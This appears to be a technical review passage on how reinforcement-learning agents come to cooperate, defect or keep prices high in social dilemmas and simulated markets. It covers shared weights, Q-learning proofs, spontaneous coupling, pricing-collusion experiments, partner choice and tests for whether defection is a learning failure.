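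The agents still defect forever if the estimate for cooperation starts below both 1 and the estimate for defection. Separate tables don't prevent the effect, because two tables with the same starting values go through the same changes.

When the agents explore independently, the missing outcomes occur again. Suppose each agent makes the lower-rated move 5% of the time. If cooperation has the higher value in the table, cooperating earns 2.85 on average and defecting earns 3.85. If defection has the higher value, the averages are 0.15 and 1.15. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, as it is for separate agents.

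Cooperation may continue even when the agents occasionally explore. Once the estimated value of defection exceeds that of cooperation, both agents switch together and mostly receive a payoff of 1. This soon lowers the estimate for defection again, and both return to cooperating. The cooperation depends on outdated estimates, not on either agent rewarding the other.

Bertrand and colleagues also use one Q-table for both players. Without exploration, the players' path from constant defection to Pavlov passes only through mutual defection and mutual cooperation. But the proof also covers low rates of independent exploration, so matching moves can't fully explain the cooperation.

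Policy-gradient agents choose moves at random, so two agents sharing a network normally produce all four outcomes. But if the program gives both agents the same random numbers, their moves match again. If this happens in a fraction ρ of rounds and the agents choose independently in the rest, cooperating appears to earn 3ρ − 1 more than defecting. This difference is −1 when ρ = 0 and +2 when ρ = 1, as before.

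Selfish updates therefore favour cooperation once ρ exceeds 1/3. This is also the reciprocity threshold c/b in the reference game, because in both cases an agent that cooperates meets more cooperation. Guo and colleagues' example code for Cleanup avoids the problem by giving each agent its own random key.

### Identical starting weights and shared experience

In a repeated symmetric game, two networks that start with identical weights and follow exact selfish gradients stay identical. They behave just like one shared network, so the earlier examples with identical agents apply to both cases. In those examples, the nearly random pair stopped cooperating, so sharing weights does not by itself get new agents past the reciprocity threshold.

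Sharing weights also removes the variety that helped some large populations recover. McAvoy and colleagues' populations relied on a few agents that started close to tit-for-tat, and Wolfe and Plotkin's relied on slow learners that stayed reciprocal. If every agent has the same policy, none can differ from the rest in these ways.

A shared replay buffer could change the outcome even if the agents have separate networks. In the previous section's example with two learning speeds, A had a reciprocity of 0.9 and B had 0.2, each cooperated half the time, and the threshold was 0.5. With separate buffers, A learns to cooperate less and B to cooperate more. If they pool their data, half of the responses come from A and half from B, so each agent learns as though its partner had a reciprocity of 0.55. This is above the threshold, so both learn to cooperate more.

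Pooling can also reduce cooperation. If A's reciprocity were 0.7, the average would be 0.45 and both agents would learn to cooperate less, whereas with separate buffers B would have learned to cooperate more. These are predictions from the arithmetic, as no experiment seems to isolate the effect of shared replay, identical starting weights or shared random draws in a social dilemma.

### Training with and without shared weights

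The SocialJax comparison mentioned earlier is the most direct test of shared weights. Guo and colleagues' PPO agents converged in essentially the same way with and without parameter sharing, except that the agents with shared weights finished training slightly sooner. This fits the calculation above, in which sharing weights leaves the selfish gradient at −1.

However, Guo and colleagues present the comparison as training curves and don't give final returns for each version, so the versions could differ modestly in individual games. Their listed configuration for Cleanup also uses only one random seed.

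Sharing rewards had a much clearer effect. The table gives their measures of cooperative behaviour for the five SocialJax games outside Cleanup and Harvest.

| Game | Cooperative behaviour measured | Individual reward | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Coins of the agent's own colour collected | 100.83 | 164.07 |
| Coop Mining | Gold mined, which takes at least two agents | 298.21 | 521.56 |
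| Mushrooms | Mushrooms eaten that reward only the other agents | 4.07 | 19.55 |
| Gift Refinement | Tokens received from other agents | 0.03 | 28.37 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Cooperative tokens collected | 58.65 | 73.67 |

As with the earlier Cleanup and Harvest figures, it is unclear whether these agents shared weights. If sharing weights had the same effect as sharing rewards, most of these gaps would show clearly in the training curves, but the Arena gap is small and might be harder to see.

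Parameter sharing may matter more when agents need different roles. Guo and colleagues note that separate networks prevent agents from converging to uniform conventions. Agents with a shared network can still divide labour if they see different things. For example, each agent might clean when it sees the river and pick apples when it sees the orchard. Two agents that see the same thing would have the same probability of taking each action.

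Self-play has also failed to produce cooperation in simpler games. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* tested it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with policies that depended only on the previous round. Every game started as though both players had just cooperated, the most favourable starting point, but policy-gradient learning still did not find a strategy that maintained cooperation. Adam and stochastic gradient descent gave similar results, although the speed of convergence depended much more on the learning rate with stochastic gradient descent.

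Piche and colleagues' language models likewise became greedy in self-play. Their method gives every game in a group the same environment seed, so differences in return within the group come only from the players' choices. The shared seed doesn't control how the two players sample their moves, so it doesn't make those moves match.

Sharing a network can make cooperation more fragile under heavy exploration, as in Weng and Lee's lattice experiment, although agents sharing one network cooperated more overall there than agents split among ten group networks. All of an agent's neighbours were copies of it when there was one network, compared with about one in ten when agents were randomly assigned to ten groups. This difference might explain the higher cooperation with one network, but that network also learned from a single pooled replay buffer, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

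### What a paper needs to report

"Parameter sharing" or "self-play" alone doesn't tell a reader which incentives the agents had. To interpret a cooperative result, readers need to know:

1. **Which rewards trained which moves.** In SocialJax, the listed PPO configuration for Cleanup uses individual reward, while the one for MAPPO, a version of PPO with a centralised value function, uses common reward. A comparison using those settings would change the incentives along with the algorithm.
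2. **What the agents shared.** Weights, starting weights, replay data and random draws can have different effects, so a paper should list each separately.
3. **How often the agents made different moves.** Two agents that independently cooperate half the time should make different moves in about half of all rounds. If they almost never do, they have had little chance to learn what exploiting a cooperator pays.
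4. **What happened with separate networks.** The comparison should keep the rewards and the amount of training per agent the same, use different starting weights, and report final returns over several random seeds.
5. **Whether cooperation survived one-sided training.** Researchers can freeze one copy and continue training the other on its own reward.

Training one agent against a frozen copy of itself would turn a policy that always cooperates into one that defects. But if the policy is grim trigger, the learner in the reference game would have no reason to stop cooperating, provided γ is above 1/3 and neither agent explores.

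## When independent learners cooperate or collude without being designed to

Two agents that share one set of weights can cooperate because they always make the same move. Learners can also cooperate because they have learned to reciprocate, or because outdated estimates keep leading them to return to cooperation. These outcomes can look identical during training. To tell them apart, researchers can stop the learning and force one agent to defect. A partner that has learned to reciprocate will respond, while a partner with no memory will continue as before.

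### From always defect to Pavlov

In the proof by Bertrand and colleagues, both players use the same table and start by defecting in every situation. Before they reach Pavlov, they learn a strategy called lose-shift, which cooperates after mutual defection and defects after every other outcome. Two lose-shift players therefore alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

If the learners don't explore, the proof holds only for certain starting estimates. The ranges below apply to the reference game at γ = 0.6, which is high enough for Pavlov to be stable.

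| Starting estimate | Range | Meaning of the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating after mutual defection | 2.5 to 4.375 | The value of defecting forever |
| Cooperating after mutual cooperation | 4.375 to 7.5 | The value of defecting next while the players alternate |

The upper limit of 7.5 is the value of cooperating forever. The estimate for defecting after mutual defection must also start below the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation.

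Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and both players defected in the last round. In that state, the table's values are 4 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. After mutual cooperation, they are 6 for defecting and 5 for cooperating.

1. **Always defect:** both players defect and receive 1 each round. Their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls toward 2.5, and after 27 rounds it drops below 3.
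2. **Lose-shift:** the players now cooperate after mutual defection, but still defect after mutual cooperation. That second defection pays only 1, so its estimate falls from 6 to 4.92 over the next ten rounds.
3. **Pavlov:** cooperating after mutual cooperation, still rated 5, now looks better. The players cooperate in every round from then on, and this estimate rises toward 7.5.

If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection starts below 2.5, the players never stop defecting. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation starts below 4.375, they alternate forever between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, earning an average of 2 per round. The length of each phase is proportional to 1/α, so a learning rate of 0.01 would make the process about ten times longer.

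The retaliation that makes cooperation stable in this example comes from the starting table, not from learning. The players never experience a round in which only one of them defects, so their estimates for what to do after such a round keep their starting values. Those values favour defection, which is also what Pavlov does in that situation.

### Exploration, neural networks and separate learners

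When players explore, one sometimes defects while the other cooperates. Bertrand and colleagues' second proof shows that these rounds do limited damage, because one update can change an estimate by at most αΔ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. In the reference game at γ = 0.6 and α = 0.01, that limit is 0.1, so a few such rounds cannot reverse a clear preference. With a small enough learning rate and exploration rate, the players reach a cooperative strategy with any desired probability below 1. However, the theorem's definition of a cooperative strategy includes lose-shift, even though two lose-shift players cooperate only every other round.

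The experiments cover milder dilemmas than the reference game. Their main payoffs are R = 3.6, S = 1.8, T = 3.8 and P = 2, so cooperating costs 0.2 and gives the partner 1.8. The ratio c/b is 0.11, compared with 0.33 in the reference game. Bertrand and colleagues also tested other payoffs, but only ones that keep c/b below 0.15. When c/b is 0.5 or more, Pavlov is not stable at any discount factor, so learners with one round of memory cannot settle on it.

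Because a deep Q-network's starting estimates are not set directly, Bertrand and colleagues first trained theirs against a random opponent. In their game, the target estimates for this training are 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating in every situation. The estimate for cooperating exceeds the theorem's limit of 6.5 after mutual defection, so the theorem does not cover this starting point. A greedy tabular learner starting from these values would still reach Pavlov, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

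In the five runs shown, the networks also took a different path from the one in the proof. They first began to cooperate after being exploited, then after mutual defection and after mutual cooperation. They went back to defecting after being exploited only around iteration 6,000, so these networks did learn to retaliate.

Bertrand and colleagues describe self-play as the main limitation of their proofs. Barfuss and Meylahn's separate learners also mostly reached Pavlov, under the conditions described in the section on exploration. But learners are never guaranteed to leave defection, because the always-defect strategy remains stable at any exploration rate, as *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) also finds.

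### Cooperation from outdated estimates

Stale estimates can also keep Q-learners cooperating in cycles, even when the learners have no memory of past rounds. Banchio and Mantegazza call this mechanism spontaneous coupling. Each agent's payoff depends on the other's move, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together.

The table shows one cycle in the reference game, with α = 0.05 and γ = 0. Each pair of numbers gives an agent's estimates for cooperating and defecting after that round.

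| Round | Moves of A and B | Payoffs | A's estimates | B's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 2.85, 2.80 | 2.85, 2.75 |
| 1 | D (exploring), C | 4, 0 | 2.85, 2.86 | 2.71, 2.75 |
| 2 | D, D | 1, 1 | 2.85, 2.77 | 2.71, 2.66 |
| 3 | C, C | 3, 3 | 2.86, 2.77 | 2.72, 2.66 |

A's experiment makes defection look slightly better to A and cooperation look worse to B, so both defect in round 2. That round lowers both agents' estimates for defection. Neither agent tries cooperating against a defector, so their estimates for cooperation still mostly reflect the rounds in which both cooperated, and both return to cooperation in round 3. Real cycles are less regular, and the agents may defect together for longer before switching back.

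B's defection in round 2 isn't a response to A's last move, though it looks like punishment. If B stopped learning after round 3, it would keep cooperating no matter how often A defected.

### How the gain from cooperation matters

Banchio and Mantegazza studied a game in which two players each have two dollars and can put them into a shared pool. The pool multiplies the money by g, which is between 1 and 2, and splits the result equally. Contributing costs a player 2 − g and gives the other player g, so the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b is (2 − g)/g. The reference game has the same ratio as this game with g = 1.5.

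They approximated learning by the limit in which updates become very small and frequent, and assumed that both agents start with the same estimates. In this limit, the cycles shrink to a point where cooperation and defection have equal estimates, and the agents divide their time between them. Such a point exists only if the exploration rate is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g), which equals 1 − √(c/b).

An exploring agent here chooses at random between the two moves, so it may still pick the one it prefers. The last column below shows the results of Banchio and Mantegazza's formula at ε = 0.1.

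| g | c/b | Exploration limit | Share of time both agents prefer cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.10 | No cooperative point |
| 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 86% |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 97% |
| 1.8 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 99% |

Even below the limit, some starting estimates lead to permanent defection. Banchio and Mantegazza began their simulations with estimates higher than any return the agents could earn. The agents learned to defect at low values of g and cooperated in irregular cycles at high ones. When the agents start with different estimates, their behaviour becomes chaotic, but the balance between cooperation and defection in the simulations remains similar.

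The discount factor doesn't appear in the exploration limit or in the share of time spent cooperating, so even agents that ignore the future can cooperate in this way. Coupling can also occur in dilemmas too harsh for Pavlov to sustain cooperation. At g = 1.2, a player who cooperates gives up two-thirds of what the other gains, yet the formula still predicts cooperation most of the time.

### Why equal update speeds remove it

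Suppose an agent could update both estimates after every round, using the payoff that each move would have earned against the partner's actual move. In the reference game, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating against the same move. If G is the estimate for defection minus the estimate for cooperation, each update gives

G ← (1 − α)G + α.

The future reward term is the same for both moves and cancels out, so G approaches 1 whatever the partner does. With α = 0.05, an agent that initially rates cooperation 1 higher than defection prefers defection after 14 rounds.

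With ordinary Q-learning, an agent that prefers defection updates its estimate for cooperation only when it explores. At ε = 0.1, it tries cooperating in 5% of rounds, so it updates its estimate for defection 19 times as often. The estimate for cooperation can therefore change little during a period of mutual defection. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a learner that updates its estimates for all actions at the same rate learns the dominant strategy in any game that has one. The result also holds when its opponents use other algorithms, but if the strategy is only weakly dominant, they must keep trying all their moves.

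The result concerns differences in learning rate between one agent's actions. Wolfe and Plotkin found that differences between agents can have the opposite effect in large populations and preserve cooperation. An independent learner also usually lacks the information to learn about all its actions at the same rate, because it sees only the payoff for the move it made.

### What feedback does to prices

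Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) tested the effect of this extra information in a pricing experiment. As Banchio and Mantegazza describe it, two firms with a marginal cost of 2 choose from 100 prices between 0.01 and 10, and all customers buy from the cheaper firm. In a single round, the only equilibria have both firms charging 2.03 or both charging 2.13. When the firms' Q-learners updated only the value of the price they had charged, prices settled above the competitive level. When they updated the value of every price, using the profit it would have earned against the rival's actual price, they learned to compete.

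Banchio and Mantegazza explain the difference using a version with only two prices, 0.5 and 2, and no costs. If both firms charge 2, each earns 1. If both charge 0.5, each earns 0.625. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 1.25 and leaves the rival with nothing, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging the high price is cooperation.

Learners that update only their estimate for the price they charged can settle at either price, depending on their starting estimates. With full feedback, they can settle only at the low price. Once the rival charges 0.5, the estimate for the high price falls to 0, because a firm charging 2 would sell nothing. High prices alone are not evidence of punishment, because the firms in this example can reach them while ignoring future profits and without remembering past prices.

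### Punishment after a price cut

Calvano and colleagues (2020) gave Q-learners the memory they needed to punish a rival. Each firm chose from 15 prices and remembered both firms' last prices, so its Q-table covered 225 possible situations and had 3,375 entries. According to Bertrand and colleagues, the algorithms learned to sustain high prices by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts.

Learning took about a million periods, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) explains why. Even if the firms chose prices completely at random, they would need 67,500 periods to visit each entry 20 times on average. But a firm cannot learn to collude with a rival that sets prices at random, because that rival doesn't punish price cuts. Exploration therefore has to decline before collusion can develop, just as it does before reciprocity can develop in the prisoner's dilemma.

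Frick repeated the experiment with soft actor-critic, a deep reinforcement learning method in which one network chooses prices and another estimates their value. The algorithm can choose any price within a range and applies what it learns about one price to similar ones. The two agents shared no parameters and saw only market prices and their own profits. Frick measured their profit gain, which is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level.

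After 50,000 periods, the average gain over 100 runs was about 0.3, and individual runs ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. To test whether punishment supported these prices, Frick stopped the learning, let prices settle for 50 periods and forced one agent to make its most profitable one-period price change. In 36% of these tests, the change did not pay. In those cases, the rival typically cut its own price for one period, and then both agents gradually raised their prices again.

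However, an unprofitable deviation isn't enough to show collusion. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 41% of deviations were already unprofitable. A firm at the competitive equilibrium has nothing to gain from changing its price, so the test identifies collusion only when prices are also high. The profitable deviations typically brought gains of only hundredths of a percent, so many runs came close to an equilibrium without reaching one.

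With three firms, the average profit gain was about 0.25, and 30% of sessions passed the test. With four firms, gains were lower, and punishment took about 100,000 periods to make a sizeable share of deviations unprofitable.

### Differences between deep learning algorithms

PPO reached a much higher profit gain than soft actor-critic in Frick's market, more than 0.8 in about 5,000 periods, but it did so by charging high prices unconditionally, so a rival could have undercut it without being punished. Judged by profits alone, PPO would rank as the more collusive algorithm, even though soft actor-critic learned strategies closer to collusion in the economic sense.

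*Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared table-based Q-learning, deep Q-networks, soft actor-critic and PPO in three models of a market. Table-based Q-learners raised concerns about collusion in all three, but the results for deep learners varied:

- **Firms with limited capacity (Bertrand–Edgeworth):** every deep learning algorithm colluded.
- **Customers who see the products as different (logit):** some set-ups led to collusion and others to competition.
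- **Customers who all buy from the cheapest firm (standard Bertrand):** one version of PPO reached both competitive and collusive outcomes. The other algorithms either colluded or settled at different prices from each other.

Overall, the study found less collusion among on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from their current policy's behaviour, and attributes this to how they explore. Frick's high profits with PPO show that this isn't a general rule about prices, and the difference between the studies may partly reflect how each identifies collusion. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) also found that PPO and deep Q-network agents could charge prices above the competitive level without being instructed to.

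### Objections to the pricing experiments

Critics argue that algorithms that learn this slowly would not threaten real markets. If firms changed prices every hour, Calvano and colleagues' million training periods would last more than a century. Frick's 50,000 periods would take about six years, which is still a long time for a market to stay the same. Frick's simulated firms also have identical and constant costs, face predictable demand and never encounter a new competitor.

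There is some evidence from real markets. Frick cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2023), in which margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one did. The increase took about two years. It is still unclear whether those algorithms learned by trial and error, as the simulated ones do.

One objection is that cooperation might appear only at carefully chosen settings. Frick reports that high profits and punishment persisted when settings changed by more than a factor of ten, although the share of runs that passed the deviation test changed. This objection is stronger for the simpler learners. Bertrand and colleagues' result depends on the starting estimates and on low exploration, and coupling disappears when exploration exceeds a certain limit.

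Most of these experiments give every firm the same algorithm, but den Boer and colleagues (2022) point out that firms choose which algorithm to use. If a firm could profit by exploiting a Q-learning rival during training, it would have no reason to use Q-learning itself. Frick replies that the experiment covers firms that have already committed to learning algorithms, and that den Boer and colleagues' analysis supports that commitment if firms are patient or the algorithms learn quickly.

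This reply doesn't show what happens when the algorithms differ. Coupling looks especially vulnerable, because a firm that updates all its prices at the same speed would learn to undercut a rival that doesn't. Punishment protects better, but Frick mainly tested deviations lasting one period. Of the unprofitable ones, 83% stayed unprofitable when the firm repeated them for five periods.

### Changing whom the learners meet

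Selfish learners can also learn to reciprocate when they choose their partners. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained deep Q-learners on the reference matrix, with γ = 0.99. Agents learned to defect every time, both in fixed pairs and in a population paired at random. When each agent could see everyone's last move and choose whom to play, the agents came to cooperate most of the time after about 15,000 episodes, over 14 runs.

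The agents first learned to defect, then to choose partners that had just cooperated and exploit them. But being chosen more often also gave cooperators more chances to earn rewards. As agents learned to retaliate, exploitation declined, and most eventually played a strategy close to tit-for-tat. More exploration sped up these changes but led to less cooperation in the end, while too little exploration kept the population from reaching the cooperative phase.

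In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) instead varied the opponents. Their agents used recurrent networks that could draw on the full history of the game, and played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1. Each agent played another learner in half of its episodes and a fixed strategy in the rest. The fixed strategies had one round of memory and randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The agents did not know which kind of opponent they faced.

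Weis and colleagues tested A2C, the ordinary policy-gradient method used in some of the Cleanup experiments. They also tested a method that trained a network to predict the course of the game and used those predictions to choose better moves. With both methods, the learners came to cooperate with each other, but they defected if they trained only against other learners or received information identifying their opponent at the start of each episode.

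Further experiments support an explanation in three steps:

1. **Adapting within a game:** an agent that faces many unknown opponents learns to work out how its current opponent plays and to respond accordingly, without changing its weights.
2. **Extortion:** a new learner trained against a frozen agent of this kind learns to exploit its adaptability. It makes cooperation the frozen agent's best response while keeping a larger share of the reward for itself.
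3. **Mutual pressure:** when two extorting agents play each other, each pushes the other to cooperate more. Their updates then reinforce this cooperation.

This explains why identifying the opponent prevents cooperation. An agent that knows its opponent from the start doesn't need to learn to adapt during the game, so the other agent has less opportunity to influence it. Because their opponents varied, these agents also regularly encountered strategies that reward cooperation, whereas Piche and colleagues' language models, which played older versions of themselves, did not.

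The last step was less reliable with A2C. The extorting agents initially moved toward cooperation, but on some random seeds they later returned to defection. Weis and colleagues also used the best A2C settings from a search, and tested only small networks on one matrix game. They suggest, but did not test, that the result could extend to large language models, which already adapt to the contents of a conversation.

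### Conditions, evidence and limits

| Source of cooperation | Conditions | Evidence | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reciprocity in Q-learning | One round of memory, suitable starting estimates, low exploration and learning rates | Proofs and simulations by Bertrand and colleagues | The proofs require self-play, and the experiments use mild dilemmas |
| Spontaneous coupling | Rarely tried moves update more slowly, and exploration is below 1 − √(c/b) | Proofs and simulations by Banchio and Mantegazza | The main proofs assume identical starting estimates, and nothing deters exploitation |
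| Punishment in pricing | Memory of past prices and long training | Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners, and deep learners tested by Frick | Only 36% of Frick's tested deviations were unprofitable, in a simplified market |
| Choice of partner | Agents see others' last moves and can choose whom to play | 14 runs by Anastassacos and colleagues | Cooperation depends on the exploration rate and disappears with random pairing |
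| Varied opponents | Memory of the whole game, and a mix of learners and unidentified fixed strategies | Ten random seeds for each of two learning methods, by Weis and colleagues | One matrix game, and a separate A2C test collapsed on some seeds |

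## Is defection a failure of learning or a correct answer?

When two selfish learners end up defecting against each other, some researchers conclude that the agents solved the problem they faced, and others conclude that they learned badly. They disagree partly about what counts as success. Experiments can settle much of the rest, and the answer differs from game to game.

### The case for each view

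An agent that maximises its own return can respond only to the partners it has. In the reference game at γ = 0.9, an agent whose partner always defects earns 10 by always defecting and 9 if it cooperates once. A better algorithm would reach the same policy sooner. Foerster and colleagues' learners defected even with exact gradients, and Piche and colleagues' language models came to defect after starting out more cooperative. On this view, anyone who wants cooperation should change the rewards or the rules of the game.

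The opposing view also judges agents by their own reward, not the group's. In the same game, two grim-trigger players earn 30 each instead of 10, and neither can gain by defecting. Cooperation therefore requires no altruism, and agents that earn only 10 have done badly by their own standard. A single agent can also fix part of the problem by accounting for its effect on its partner's learning, which the ordinary update omits. Foerster and colleagues found that each player had an incentive to add a term for this effect.

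Both arguments can be right about the same pair of agents. Each agent's policy is the best reply to the other's, but the learning process led them to a poor equilibrium.

### Describing learners or advising them

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) argued in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* that researchers in multi-agent learning pursue several distinct agendas and should separate them. Leibo and colleagues draw on that paper to distinguish prescriptive research, on what each agent should do, from descriptive research, on the social effects that emerge when every agent uses a particular learning rule.

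Leibo and colleagues place their experiments in the descriptive group. They treat independent learning as a form of bounded rationality, in which agents don't reason about one another's learning. They call the resulting non-stationarity "a feature, not a bug" because the real situations they want to model have it too. Their description of how Q-learners behave could be wrong, but it doesn't include a standard for judging whether the Q-learners succeed or fail, which an engineer choosing an algorithm would need.

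Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, replied that multi-agent learning includes problems that game theory can't usefully frame. This bears on the dispute over defection because both sides take their standard from game theory. Researchers can calculate the best replies and equilibria of a matrix game, but in a grid game they have to estimate them by experiment, usually by comparing a few trained policies.

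### Three tests

Researchers can freeze all agents but one and check whether the remaining agent could get more reward with a different policy. If it could, it has learned badly by any standard. Mutual defection passes this test in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the repeated game so does mutual grim trigger. Researchers therefore can't use the test to decide which of the two the learners should have reached.

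**Adapting partners.** The others may also respond to a change by learning something new. Suppose two agents always defect in the reference game, and one switches to tit-for-tat. It loses 1 in the opening round, when it cooperates alone, and then defects along with its partner at no further cost. If the partner starts cooperating k rounds later and continues, the first agent receives 4 in that round and 3 in every later one. The switch changes its return by

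−1 + γᵏ [3 + 2γ/(1 − γ)].

The gain is positive if the partner changes within 28 rounds at γ = 0.9, or within 527 rounds at γ = 0.99. The partner has to try cooperating to discover that doing so increases its return, and deep learners often need thousands of episodes to change their behaviour. The gain would then come in later episodes. A learner that maximises its return against the current partner doesn't take those episodes into account.

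*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) provides evidence from CleanUp-lite, a simplified two-player version of Cleanup. Learning-aware agents, which take their partners' learning into account, influenced what naive learners learned. The naive learners also earned more with these agents than with the other kinds of partner in the comparison. The learning-aware agents learned to cooperate when they trained with a mixture of naive learners and other learning-aware agents.

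In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), an agent called the innovator played Cleanup with partners designed to adapt by imitating it. The innovator periodically went to clean the river, and several imitators joined it. Cleaning is more worthwhile when it leads others to clean too, but the researchers built that response into the imitators. Partners that learn only from their own reward may stay in the orchard instead of helping to clean.

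Researchers can train agents on a common reward, the group's total, and see whether they cooperate. In most of the experiments described earlier they did, which shows that those agents could learn to cooperate and that their individual incentives had prevented it. The test doesn't show whether the agents could have earned more while remaining selfish, so it doesn't settle whether defection was a failure of learning or a correct answer.

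Hughes and colleagues reject joint reward as a baseline because it assumes away the problem they study, which is how cooperation emerges among individuals. They also argue that it rewards agents for events they didn't cause, that designers may lack access to everyone's rewards, and that agents trained this way overfit to their co-players. These are objections to joint reward as a solution, but it is still useful for diagnosis, because agents that fail even with a joint reward must have some problem besides selfishness.

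### Does a lone cleaner gain?

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates alone earns less than it would under mutual defection. This may not be true in Cleanup. In Hughes and colleagues' version, the river starts dirty, cleaning doesn't reduce an agent's reward, and everyone earns zero if nobody cleans. Unless another agent fines it, a lone cleaner can't earn less than zero, and it earns more if it collects even one apple.

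The rules McKee and colleagues used to train their agents suggest how one cleaner could manage this. On each step, an empty spot regrows its apple with probability 0.03 if the river is clean. That probability falls steadily to zero as waste rises to 32% of the river. A new piece of waste appears with probability 0.5 per step.

Suppose the river has 100 tiles, the orchard has 50 empty spots and each use of the beam clears one tile. An agent that cleans for 40 steps removes 40 pieces of waste while about 20 new ones arrive, which lowers the total from 32 to 12. The river takes about 40 more steps to fill up again, and roughly 19 apples grow in that time. If five agents share the apples equally, the cleaner gets nearly four instead of none, and so does each of the four free-riders.

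A small change in the rules reverses the answer. If each use of the beam subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, as in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, the same cleaner would lose 40, more than it gains from its few apples. Neglecting the river would then be the best reply to four agents that never clean.

The most detailed data come from McKee and colleagues' human participants, who played in groups of five. The researchers counted a person as a cooperator if they cleaned on at least 76 of an episode's 2,000 steps. The table shows the average number of apples each person collected.

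| The other four players | Person cooperates | Person defects |
|---|---|---|
| All defect | 150.0 | 109.6 |
| All cooperate | 372.2 | 465.5 |

A lone cooperator collected about 40 more apples than a member of a group where everyone defected. But when the other four cooperated, a defector collected about 93 more than a cooperator. This is a game of Chicken, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other.

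Hughes and colleagues explain how to find the equilibria of such a game from its Schelling diagram. The number of cooperators tends to rise where cooperating earns more reward and fall where defecting does. In this case it should settle between none and all, with some players cleaning and others free-riding. Wei and colleagues' selfish pairs fit this pattern, always ending with one cleaner and one free-rider.

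The human data have several weaknesses. People chose how much to clean, so groups with one cooperator may have differed in other ways from groups with none. People counted as defectors could still clean for up to 75 steps. Each episode began with a clean river and a full orchard, which is why people in neglectful groups collected any apples. The statistical test treated episodes as independent, although each group played 14 of them.

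McKee and colleagues' regressions allow a second estimate. Within a group, a person who cleaned for one more step than average collected 0.97 fewer apples than average. Across groups, one more step of average cleaning went with 3.69 more apples per person. If one of five people cleans for an extra step, the group average rises by 0.2 steps and that person's cleaning rises by 0.8 steps relative to the average. If these correlations are causal, the person gains 0.74 apples from the cleaner river and loses 0.78 by cleaning more than the others, so they roughly break even. This is what one would expect if the first person to clean gains and the last one loses.

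*OpenSocialJax* (2026) found the same pattern with five agents run by a language model, GPT-6-Luna. Prompts told each agent to cooperate or defect, and the roles rotated across three seeds. In its version of Cleanup, an agent earned more by cooperating when the other four defected, but more by defecting when the other four cooperated. In its version of Harvest, defecting paid more however many others cooperated. Because the agents were following instructions, the experiment measures the incentives, not what selfish learners would discover.

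The main evidence that a lone cleaner gains nothing comes from Guo and colleagues, who report that apples grow in their version only if at least three of the seven agents clean the river. Total neglect therefore passes the fixed-partner test in that version. But if two agents already clean, a third makes apples grow, so three cleaners and four free-riders could form another equilibrium, in which everyone earns more than zero. Learners that neglect the river would then be missing a better equilibrium, as they do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

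The threshold may also depend on Guo and colleagues' choice of cooperators, which had learned to clean in groups where others helped. An agent trained alone against six free-riders might clean longer and make some apples grow without help.

Willis and colleagues found that both their selfish and cooperative policies tended to clean the river, though the cooperative ones typically started cleaning at a lower level of pollution. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that agents learned to clean much more slowly without a small reward for it. It attributes the slower learning to the lack of an incentive, but slow discovery of a delayed benefit would produce the same result.

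A zero return alone doesn't show that learning failed. The selfish agents that Mohamed and colleagues trained also earned zero in Escape Room, where refusing to pull the lever is correct because pulling it rewards only other agents.

The evidence suggests that total neglect of the river is a learning failure in versions of Cleanup where cleaning carries no penalty and one agent alone can make apples grow. Free-riding on others' work can still be a best reply in the same game. A direct test would take a group that has learned to neglect the river, freeze all but one member, and retrain that member on its own reward. No published study seems to have done this.

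### When economists call cooperation the mistake

Economists have a similar dispute about cooperation, in the form of pricing algorithms that keep prices high. According to Banchio and Mantegazza, Calvano and colleagues warned that high prices alone could be a "mistake" by poorly designed algorithms, and therefore examined the strategies that produced the prices.

Banchio and Mantegazza attribute such mistakes to spontaneous coupling, in which learners keep returning to a dominated action, one that earns less than some other action whatever the rival does. They contrast this with cartels and tacit collusion, in which firms intend to collude. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms learned to punish price cuts, which brings them closer to a collusive equilibrium.

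The tests distinguish a coupled rival from one that has learned to punish. In the two-price market described earlier, suppose researchers freeze a coupled rival while it prefers the high price. The rival has no memory and can't respond to a price cut, so undercutting it raises a firm's profit from 1 to 1.25 for as long as it stays frozen. The high price therefore fails the fixed-partner test. A rival that has learned to punish still reacts to a price cut when frozen, so undercutting it can lower the firm's profit.

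If the coupled rival keeps learning, it will eventually cut its price too, and both firms will then earn 0.625. Assuming they stay there and future profits aren't discounted, undercutting is more profitable only if the rival takes more than 60% of the remaining periods to respond. Banchio and Mantegazza expect it to respond quickly, so the dominated action can earn a firm more than the dominant one once the rival's learning is included.

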